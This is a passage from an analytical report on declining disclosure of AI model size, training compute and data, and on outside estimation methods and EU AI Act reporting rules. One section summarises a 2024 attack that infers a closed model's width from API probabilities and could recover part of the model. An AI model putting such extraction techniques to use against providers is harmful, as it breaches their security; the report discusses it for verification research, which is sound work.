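The longer comparison, from 37 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, isn't much more reliable. In 2025 the AI agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the 2023 team had no such agent. But the agent found almost nothing extra about data, compute and other inputs, which companies mostly describe in a few long documents, so the missed information probably mattered little for the numbers a verifier wants.

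### AI21 Labs and other losses

Comparing what one company said about the same item in both years avoids most of these problems. The clearest loss of information is at AI21 Labs. In 2024 the company reported that training its Jurassic-2 model took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) also records a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters for every token and was trained on the data only once, the six-operations rule implies a size of about 83 billion parameters.

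For its next flagship, Jamba 1.6, AI21 answered both questions about compute with "Not Disclosed" and gave no reason. When asked for the amount of data, it instead gave the number of parameters, 398 billion in total, of which 94 billion are active. AI21 may have misread the question at first, but it corresponded with the team about its scores and still did not supply a token count. It said that it had used about 1,500 processors of three types, but not for how long. Outsiders therefore know the active size of Jamba 1.6 but can't estimate its training compute.

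AI21 offered Jurassic-2 only through an API. It let anyone download Jamba 1.6 but said less about its training than it had about Jurassic-2's. Meta did much the same with Llama 4.

AI21 didn't retract the old figures. It had also disclosed the size of the Jurassic-2 training set specifically for the 2024 index. The reversal shows that voluntarily disclosing information about one model doesn't oblige a company to do the same for the next. AI21 scored only 25 in 2023, when the team relied on public information, so the reversal doesn't show that the company abandoned a long habit of openness.

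Wan and colleagues also note that OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of the computers for GPT-4 in 2024, but named no provider for o3 in 2025. Although OpenAI was widely known to work with Microsoft, the omission matters because a verifier needs to know which company to ask for records. A cloud provider has its own records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, and a verifier could compare them with the developer's declaration.

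Meta reported using 16,000 A100 chips for Llama 2. For Llama 4 it reported 7.38 million H100 chip-hours but not the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial loss. This omission matters less to a verifier than AI21's, because chip-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating compute. The number of chips would mainly help a verifier work out how long the run lasted or match it to a particular data centre.

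Some companies disclosed more on the same item. IBM reported 2.5 trillion tokens of training data for its 2024 model, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), and 12 trillion for its newer models in 2025. Wan and colleagues give examples of lost disclosures but don't count them. With nine unchanged indicators and nine companies scored in both years, they could have made 81 comparisons and reported how many showed more disclosure and how many showed less. That would have been a much better test of decline than the change in the average.

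### What IBM's score proves

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest total in any edition, and met all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none of them. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely an organisational choice. They accept that copyright lawsuits and heavy investment in compute give companies reasons to withhold information, but argue that pressures shared by the whole industry can't explain such large differences between companies.

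To support this, they leave out IBM, Midjourney and Mistral and write that, in every large group of indicators on inputs, one of the remaining companies scores 0% while another scores at least 90%. Their results match that claim for compute, where Writer scored 100%, and for acquiring data, where AI21 scored 92%, but not for data properties, where the best score after IBM's was Writer's 40%.

IBM may simply have had less to lose by disclosing. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives the compute for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier version of the model the team scored, as 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than twice GPT-3's compute, five years later, and about 1/67 of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1. IBM put the total cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. These figures would help a rival budget for a small model for business use, but not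 for the next version of GPT or Claude.

IBM also had customers who wanted the information. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the legal risk if the developer trained it on stolen books, and IBM's advertising makes this point about other companies' models. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. But one developer that refused to take part told the index team that such transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers.

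Amazon's score supports the view that IBM and Writer had less at stake. Wan and colleagues also class Amazon as a business-focused company, but it scored only 39 and met none of the indicators on model information. It also invests far more in AI than any of the other three companies in that group. But four companies are too few to separate the effect of customer type from the effect of scale.

IBM's disclosures weaken some reasons for secrecy more than others. IBM named Schellman, an auditing firm, as an outside party with direct access to its training data. Google would not name any such party, and the size of its models hardly explains that refusal. IBM also explained how it calculated its compute, so the calculation is clearly manageable.

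IBM's score can't show whether publishing a compute total would hurt a leading developer of closed models commercially, and no such developer has recently tested this by publishing one. Meta is a better example than IBM because it was competing with the leading developers when it published its figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1. But Meta was giving the whole model away, so it lost little more by publishing the figure. The nearest precedents among closed models are GPT-3 and PaLM, whose developers published size, tokens and compute before language models were a large business.

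For a verifier, IBM's answers are valuable as a model of what a good declaration contains. IBM multiplied a measured speed of 6.8 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour by 832,102 chip-hours to get its total. The rule gives almost the same result:

6 × 8 billion parameters × 12 trillion tokens = 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP

The two differ by less than 2%. This is better evidence than the agreement among GPT-3's figures, provided IBM measured the speed on its machines and did not calculate it with the same rule.

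IBM also disclosed that developing the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.30 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times the total for the 8-billion-parameter model's final run. The family includes other models, so not all of the difference is research. Still, a verifier who asked only about one final run would miss most of IBM's computing.

### Counting models instead of companies

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable AI models by how developers released them. The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects notable models for their technical advances, historical importance or citations. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and made the training code open source for four. The most common kind of release was API access, with 45 models.

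These figures show that developers now release most of the important models without the means to reproduce them. But the figures don't measure whether developers reported size, compute or data. A company can publish all three without releasing its code, as OpenAI mostly did with GPT-3, and an API-only model can come with a full technical report.

Changes in who makes notable models can also affect the trend. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code, but models with unreleased code have increasingly outnumbered the open-source ones since. Industry's share of notable models grew over the same period, and in 2025 companies produced 87 of them and universities produced one. Universities have fewer commercial reasons to keep code private, so some of the change may reflect their shrinking share rather than growing secrecy among companies. OpenAI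 made 19 of the 2025 models, so its policy alone noticeably affects the total.

The database also keeps changing. The report counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, but its companion web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. The figure of 80 out of 95 comes from a February 2026 snapshot, and the proportion may have changed since.

The report's chart of parameter counts gives more evidence about disclosure, though indirectly. Reported sizes have stayed near 1 trillion parameters for three years. The report attributes this partly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not disclosing the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models. Because the chart can include only reported sizes, its line can stay level while the largest models keep growing if the companies that build them stop reporting.

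The line is therefore flat because reports are missing, and it doesn't show whether models have kept growing. Developers may have improved data and post-training instead of making models larger.

Some of the model sizes that the report uses also do not come from formal disclosures. It says that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. That implies almost 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4, which is probably the figure Elon Musk gave at an investment conference. The report's charts of dataset size and training time include GPT-4, for which OpenAI published neither. A researcher who counted the points on these charts would overestimate how much developers disclose.

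Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026. None came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This agrees with the low FMTI scores for data, but there is no earlier count to compare it with.

The *AI Index* shows training compute still rising, unlike parameter counts, but not because developers report it more often. When developers don't report compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware, from the model's design and data, or from its test scores. Stanford HAI warns that its recent comparison of American and Chinese models can't be fully substantiated because American developers have not reported their models' training compute.

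## Estimating size and compute from outside: GPT-5 and other undisclosed models

When developers stopped publishing training compute, outsiders began to estimate it. Epoch AI has made the most systematic attempt, and its estimates fill many of the gaps in the *AI Index*. Epoch AI explains each figure in its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and these explanations show how much the estimates still depend on what developers choose to disclose.

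### Three routes to training compute

If a developer has published the parameter count and the number of training tokens, Epoch multiplies the two and applies the six-operations rule. This method requires the most disclosure from the developer, although for an open-weight model only the token count has to come from the developer. Epoch estimated Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B this way.

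A different calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × rated operations per second × utilisation

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Nvidia rates an A100 at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 95 days at full speed would give 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to a utilisation (the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful training work) of about 33%.

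Developers seldom publish utilisation. Epoch AI's documentation page *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs and says Epoch fills gaps using comparable models from the same period. On the leaked GPT-4 figures, that range gives 1.9 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But in a separate analysis based on Nvidia's H800 chips, Epoch assumed only 15% to 35% for pretraining, which would put the same leak at 9.6 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with the lower end below 10^25. For reinforcement learning, Epoch assumed 5% to 20%, because much of that stage is spent generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. Total chip-hours therefore become harder to convert into FLOP as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, unless the developer reports the two stages separately.

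Training compute can also be estimated from a developer's remarks about cost, without a chip count. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, and an hour on an H100 costs $2, Anthropic bought 15 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The total cost, hourly price and utilisation could each easily be different, and Epoch's range for the model is 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

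If Epoch has neither training details nor hardware details, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, such as MMLU (a large set of exam questions) or GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. This method requires nothing from the developer except access to the model. Epoch estimated the compute of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way.

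Epoch tested the method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Overestimates are expected for unusually efficient models, because they score like models trained with more compute.

Test scores are least useful for estimating the training compute of the newest models, which developers have disclosed the least about. Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which write out long chains of working before they answer and may score higher for the same training compute. It also didn't apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because training methods had improved since the other models came out and the estimate would probably have been too high.

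### What the precision labels mean

The list covers 33 models as of mid-2025. Epoch labels each estimate high-precision, low-precision or speculative, and the table shows how many models have each label.

| Label | Models | Of these, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 0 | Parameters and tokens, or the developer's statements |
| Low-precision | 14 | 9 | Benchmark scores, cost, partial hardware details |
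| Speculative | 10 | 10 | Comparison with other models and the developer's resources |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of the 19 has a high-precision estimate. For eight of the ten speculative entries, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure and says only that the model probably passed 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 models that it believes fell short of 10^25 FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they passed it.

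An estimate can be labeled high precision even if nobody has checked its inputs. The largest in the list, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, has that label and is based on training time, available hardware, and published material and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. The label is reasonable if those statements are true.

Epoch's main database uses slightly different labels. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Since June 2024 these ranges have been 90% confidence intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the stated range.

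In Epoch's list, "speculative" seems to mean a narrower range than a factor of 30 either way. Epoch gives Claude Opus 4 a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A factor of 30 would allow anything from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27, but Epoch's note on the model gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Many models have no estimate at all. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that only 44 of the 70 notable models it counted for 2023 had a value for training compute.

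### The GPT-5 estimate

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had trained each numbered GPT with roughly a hundred times the compute of the previous one, and many people assumed that GPT-5 would continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it didn't, and that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The reinforcement learning techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training so productive that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now do as well with $20 million of pretraining and the same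 $2 million of post-training.

This shows that OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch suggests it would have chosen to do so to save time, because it was under pressure from competitors. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes experiments and specially made training tasks, both of which are slower and more expensive with a big model. Epoch concludes that the company applied as much reinforcement learning as it could manage to a smaller model. This explanation is plausible, but all the evidence for it is circumstantial.

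Epoch's own list also gives little support to the claim that GPT-5 "very likely" used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on test scores, and Epoch's median estimate for GPT-5 is near 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That gap of about 28% is far too small to justify "very likely" when the score-based method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The claim makes more sense if the listed figure for GPT-4.5 is too low. Epoch seems to think it may be, since its note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model.

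The median estimate for GPT-5, a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on the assumption that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 200% of the pretraining compute. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 45%, which implies pretraining of roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With that much pretraining, the total would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP if reinforcement learning added only 10%, and a little over 10^26 if it added 200%. Uncertainty about this one stage could therefore move the estimate across a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

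The pretraining estimate is no more certain. By the six-operations rule, 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fit a model with 100 billion active parameters and 58 trillion training tokens, or one with 200 billion and 29 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's active parameter count, its number of training tokens or reinforcement learning's share of the compute, so outsiders have to guess all three. Even for the older GPT-4o, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending used a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, meant to cover the middle 80% of possibilities.

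Suppose the median is right, the 90% range is a factor of four either way (1.25 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP), and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The upper edge of the range is then 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is twice the median, which is halfway to that edge on a logarithmic scale, or 0.82 standard deviations above the median. About 21% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the chance that GPT-5 passed the threshold would be about one in five.

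The factor of four is an assumption, so the next table repeats the calculation for other widths, including those of Epoch's three database labels. It also gives the chance that GPT-5's training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

| Width of the 90% range, either way | Chance above 10^26 FLOP | Chance below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
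| Factor of 2 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Factor of 3 ("Confident") | 15% | 1% |
| Factor of 4 | 21% | 3% |
| Factor of 10 ("Likely") | 31% | 13% |
| Factor of 30 ("Speculative") | 37% | 22% |

The chance of exceeding 10^26 also depends on the median. If the median should have been 7 × 10^25, an uncertainty of a factor of four either way would put that chance at about one in three. An estimate like this can show fairly reliably whether a model exceeds the lower threshold, but at the higher one it does little more than give a regulator a reason to ask OpenAI for the figure.

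Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also leaves open whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training data. Meta's use of Behemoth to teach Maverick raised the same question.

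### Size from price and speed

Outsiders can start with a rough guess at a model's active parameter count based on its price and speed. Chips have to fetch the active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a model with fewer of them is faster and cheaper to run.

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated the size of GPT-4o from its price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second for each user, while GPT-4o generated 100 to 150. Erdil used an internal Epoch model of serving costs to calculate how fast and how cheaply a company could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. The best match for GPT-4o was a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total.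 Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The profit margin is the hardest input to pin down because outsiders can see only the price. If a chip costs $3 an hour and output sells for $10 per million tokens, each chip has to produce 83 tokens per second across all its users for OpenAI to break even on output. If OpenAI charged three times its costs, the figure would be 250 tokens per second, which calls for a considerably smaller model.

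Erdil also assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a number OpenAI has never published. If GPT-4 was half that size, the estimate for GPT-4o would also need to change.

The evidence on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weaker. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served about 60 tokens per second. A very well-tuned system might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, noted that the model slowed little on long texts, and guessed that it had 400 billion parameters.

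Erdil estimated about an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Epoch later predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI no longer publishes the size or training compute of its main models, so outsiders can check these forecasts only against other estimates.

### Width from API outputs

In 2024, two groups of researchers, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, found a much more exact method, which let them infer a closed model's width, the number of values it passes from one layer to the next. The method used the probabilities that an API returned along with the text.

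The method relies on the last step of the model's calculation, which multiplies a list of values as long as the model's width by a large table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but if the width is 4,096, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 basic patterns. Once a researcher has collected score lists for about 4,096 different prompts, each new list can be built from the earlier ones, and the number at which this starts is the width. The APIs showed probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but they also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so researchers could make each token's probability visible in turn and reconstruct the full list.

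A model's width alone doesn't determine its parameter count. Someone who knew only GPT-3's width and guessed that it had between 60 and 120 layers would estimate 109 billion to 217 billion parameters using the formula 12 × layers × width². That is a reasonable range around the true 175 billion, but the formula fails for a mixture-of-experts model, where the estimate also requires the number of experts.

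The providers then restricted the outputs that had made the attack possible. They had good security reasons, because the same technique could recover part of the model itself. But this also means that a provider can remove a source of forensic evidence by changing its API. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) states that most commercial providers don't expose the full probabilities such methods need.

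### Size from what a model remembers

Two methods published in 2026 estimate a model's size from its written answers alone. Both rely on memory, because a model can't work out a fact such as the year a small museum opened by reasoning and has to store it in its parameters. Experiments suggest that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li later removed ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311 in the current version of the paper. Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's parameter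 count from its score.

Li then left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate. The estimate for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on is 2.0 trillion parameters, with a range from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

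These estimates are more cautious than those in the first version, which put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and circulated widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran Li's code for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer on file. The code also departed from the paper's penalty for wrong answers by replacing negative scores with zero. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on hard questions should have been negative. Replacing those scores with zero raised the small models' results and flattened the line relating score to size, so high scores corresponded to far too many parameters. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

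In response to the criticism, Li said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days. He also listed the estimates for GPT-5.5 under various scoring rules and choices of calibration models, which ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Given that spread, he wrote, "no single point estimate is honest", and the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The current version drops the penalty and reports ranges, which is an improvement. But several of the scoring rules fit the open models about equally well, so verifiers can't use that fit to choose among the estimates for GPT-5.5.

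Refusals cause another large error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of the questions correctly, and its successor, Sonnet 4, 51.1%. That 21.5-point gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size on Li's line, but Anthropic almost certainly didn't shrink the model that much. On one of the harder levels, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the time and 3.7 Sonnet 15%. Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

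Nikolić aims only for a lower bound on model size. He gave models short passages from 37 famous texts, among them *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models remember more of these texts. He combined each model's accuracy across all texts and passage lengths into one score, then fitted a curve relating score to size for 19 open-weight models that use all their parameters for every token. When he left each model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size from the rest, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

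For closed models, he halves the estimate to be safe. He also tests whether the model beats each known model by a statistically significant margin, and reports whichever bound is higher. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound was always below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, got a bound of 111 billion.

Nikolić's estimate can be too high, although he argues that it shouldn't be, because a mixture-of-experts model can't remember more than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. He estimated 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion. The bound stayed below the true size only because it is half the estimate. The bounds have held so far, but they aren't guaranteed to.

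The table compares the two methods on closed models that both papers cover. Li's figures for the two Claude models come from runs with reasoning on, but Nikolić's method requires it to be off.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
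| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |

The results are compatible mostly because both are so imprecise. Nikolić's bound narrows Li's range only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nikolić assumes that developers aren't trying to hide a model's size. A developer that wanted to hide it could train the model to forget famous texts or refuse requests for them, which would lower the bound.

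Even an accurate result would be of limited use for estimating compute, because memory depends mainly on total parameters and compute depends on active ones. In Li's data, total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models much better than active parameters did. If 5% of GPT-5's parameters are active, about the same share as in DeepSeek-V3, Li's range implies 31 billion to 315 billion active parameters. With 58 trillion training tokens, pretraining would have taken between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is as wide as the gap between the two thresholds, even with the active share and token count assumed to be known.

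### The shortage of known cases

All of these methods depend on figures from other models. Li and Nikolić need models of known size, Epoch needs models of known compute to interpret test scores, and Erdil needed a size for GPT-4. The hardware calculation needs utilisation figures from measured runs. API outputs can reveal a model's width without such figures, but converting width into a parameter count requires knowing how deep models of that width usually are.

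How long models of known size remain useful for calibration depends on the test. Li found that at a fixed size, scores on GPQA's hardest set of questions rose by about two percentage points a month, so a curve fitted to last year's models will overestimate the size of this year's. But among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to disprove an earlier version of this result and couldn't. This is a good reason to estimate size from factual recall, because old models remain usable for calibration.

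Open-weight developers still release models of known size, but few are as large as the biggest closed models may be. Li's set has only two cases above a trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion and the Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 pair at about 1 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is an extrapolation. Nikolić's largest reference model has 405 billion parameters, so his comparison test can't give any model a bound higher than that.

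Reliable figures are scarcer for compute. Apart from xAI's models, the largest high-precision figures in Epoch's list are 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and a preliminary 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. The only high-precision figure above 10^26 FLOP is for Grok-3, and it depends on statements from xAI and Musk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published no compute figures for reinforcement learning that could replace the guess of 10% to 200% for GPT-5.

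Without such figures, researchers base estimates on other estimates, so an error in one carries over to the next. The startup Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch applied this to its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, then raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection had reported using that much for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch also based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had inferred from test scores.

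The reported error rates also come from tests on open or well-documented models. They measure how well the size of one such model can be predicted from the others, and closed models may differ in ways the tests can't detect. Li's method is far off even for some open models, putting Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion parameters when it has 109 billion, and Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion. Nobody outside its developer would know if a closed model were equally unusual.

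A few figures for retired models would greatly improve outside estimates. If OpenAI published GPT-4's parameter count and training compute, Erdil could correct the estimate for GPT-4o, and Epoch could correct those for GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5. If Google and Anthropic also published similar figures for two or three old models each, researchers could test for the first time whether the largest developers' closed models follow the same curves as open ones.

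## What the law makes developers report, and to whom

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record most of what OpenAI published about GPT-3, but very little of it reaches the public. Developers must give the exact numbers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, only if it asks for them. The transparency laws for AI developers in California and New York do not require them to report parameter counts or total compute.

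### Who sees which numbers in the EU

The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for each model and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include training compute, training time and the number of data points. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, includes a form for this documentation.

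The *Model Documentation Form* sets a different level of precision for each reader:

| Information | Public | Customers who build on the model | National authorities, on request | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Nothing | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges | Two significant figures |
| Training compute | Nothing | Nothing | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
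| Training time | Nothing | Nothing | One of four ranges | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges, in a separate summary | Nothing | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Sources of data | Described in the summary | Broad kinds | Broad kinds, and how the developer obtained the data | The same as national authorities |

The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing more. It also gives customers less than the Act seems to require. The European Commission's *Annex 12* page lists the "number of parameters" among the details a developer must give companies that build on its model, but the Code's form gives them only a range, and the top range is "more than 1 trillion". Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, so the form would add nothing to that estimate.

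The AI Office receives these forms only when it requests them. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. It must keep the answers confidential and protect them against hackers.

Signatories must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The duty covers documents about the data, not the data itself, but such records might still have made it somewhat easier for the New York court to deal with GPT-3's pirated books.

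### Checking one answer against another

A completed form lacks two of the things an official would need to apply the six-operations rule. One is the number of active parameters, because the form has a field only for the total. DeepSeek-V3 would appear as 6.7 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the true figure. A developer could mention the active count in its description of the architecture, but the recommended length for that description is 20 words.

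The form also records the size of the dataset, which can differ from the number of training tokens. GPT-3's five sources contained 499 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained it on 300 billion. Using the dataset size in the rule would overestimate GPT-3's compute by about two-thirds.

The chip-days are more helpful. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, or 111,000 chip-days, which the form would let it round to 1 × 10^5. An official would then know only that the true number was between 95,000 and 150,000. With a declared 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the official could calculate that the chips ran at between 26% and 41% of their 16-bit limit, which is believable. Officials can therefore catch a large misstatement even when the answer is heavily rounded, as long as the developer did not calculate one number from the other.

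The AI Office can ask for additional information, which could fill these gaps. A harder problem is that each developer chooses and describes its own method of counting compute, so two companies' totals may not be comparable even if both are honest. The Commission has the power to set measurement methods that would make documentation "comparable and verifiable", and the form was written for use until it does.

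### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and applies stricter rules to it. This is the only case in which the developer must report without being asked. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and include the information needed to show this.

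The second condition can bring the notification forward by weeks or months. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days and expects to run them at 40% of their rated speed. The training run would pass 10^25 FLOP on about the 29th day and finish at roughly 3 × 10^25. The developer would know this when it approved the plan, so the two-week notification period could end before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page reproduces the reasoning, which is that training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance.

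A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has reported it, including after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It could learn of such a model from outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's.

The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The public can infer from the list only whether a model's training compute is above the legal threshold, and even that is uncertain because the Commission can also list a model for reasons other than its compute.

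### The public summary of training data

Training data is the only one of the three subjects that the Act requires developers to report publicly. Every developer has to publish a summary of the data it trained on, including developers of open-weight models, many of whom are exempt from the documentation duties. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what goes into the summary.

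The size ranges are very wide. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The training datasets of GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 would all fall in this range. The Commission left the exact mix of sources out of the template to protect trade secrets. Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the template, criticizes the AI Office in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for settling for broad ranges instead of precise figures for dataset size and composition.

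How much detail a developer owes depends on where the data came from:

- For licensed data, it only has to say whether it has licences and for what kinds of content.
- It has to name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.
- It has to name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content.
- For pages it crawled itself, it has to list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each.

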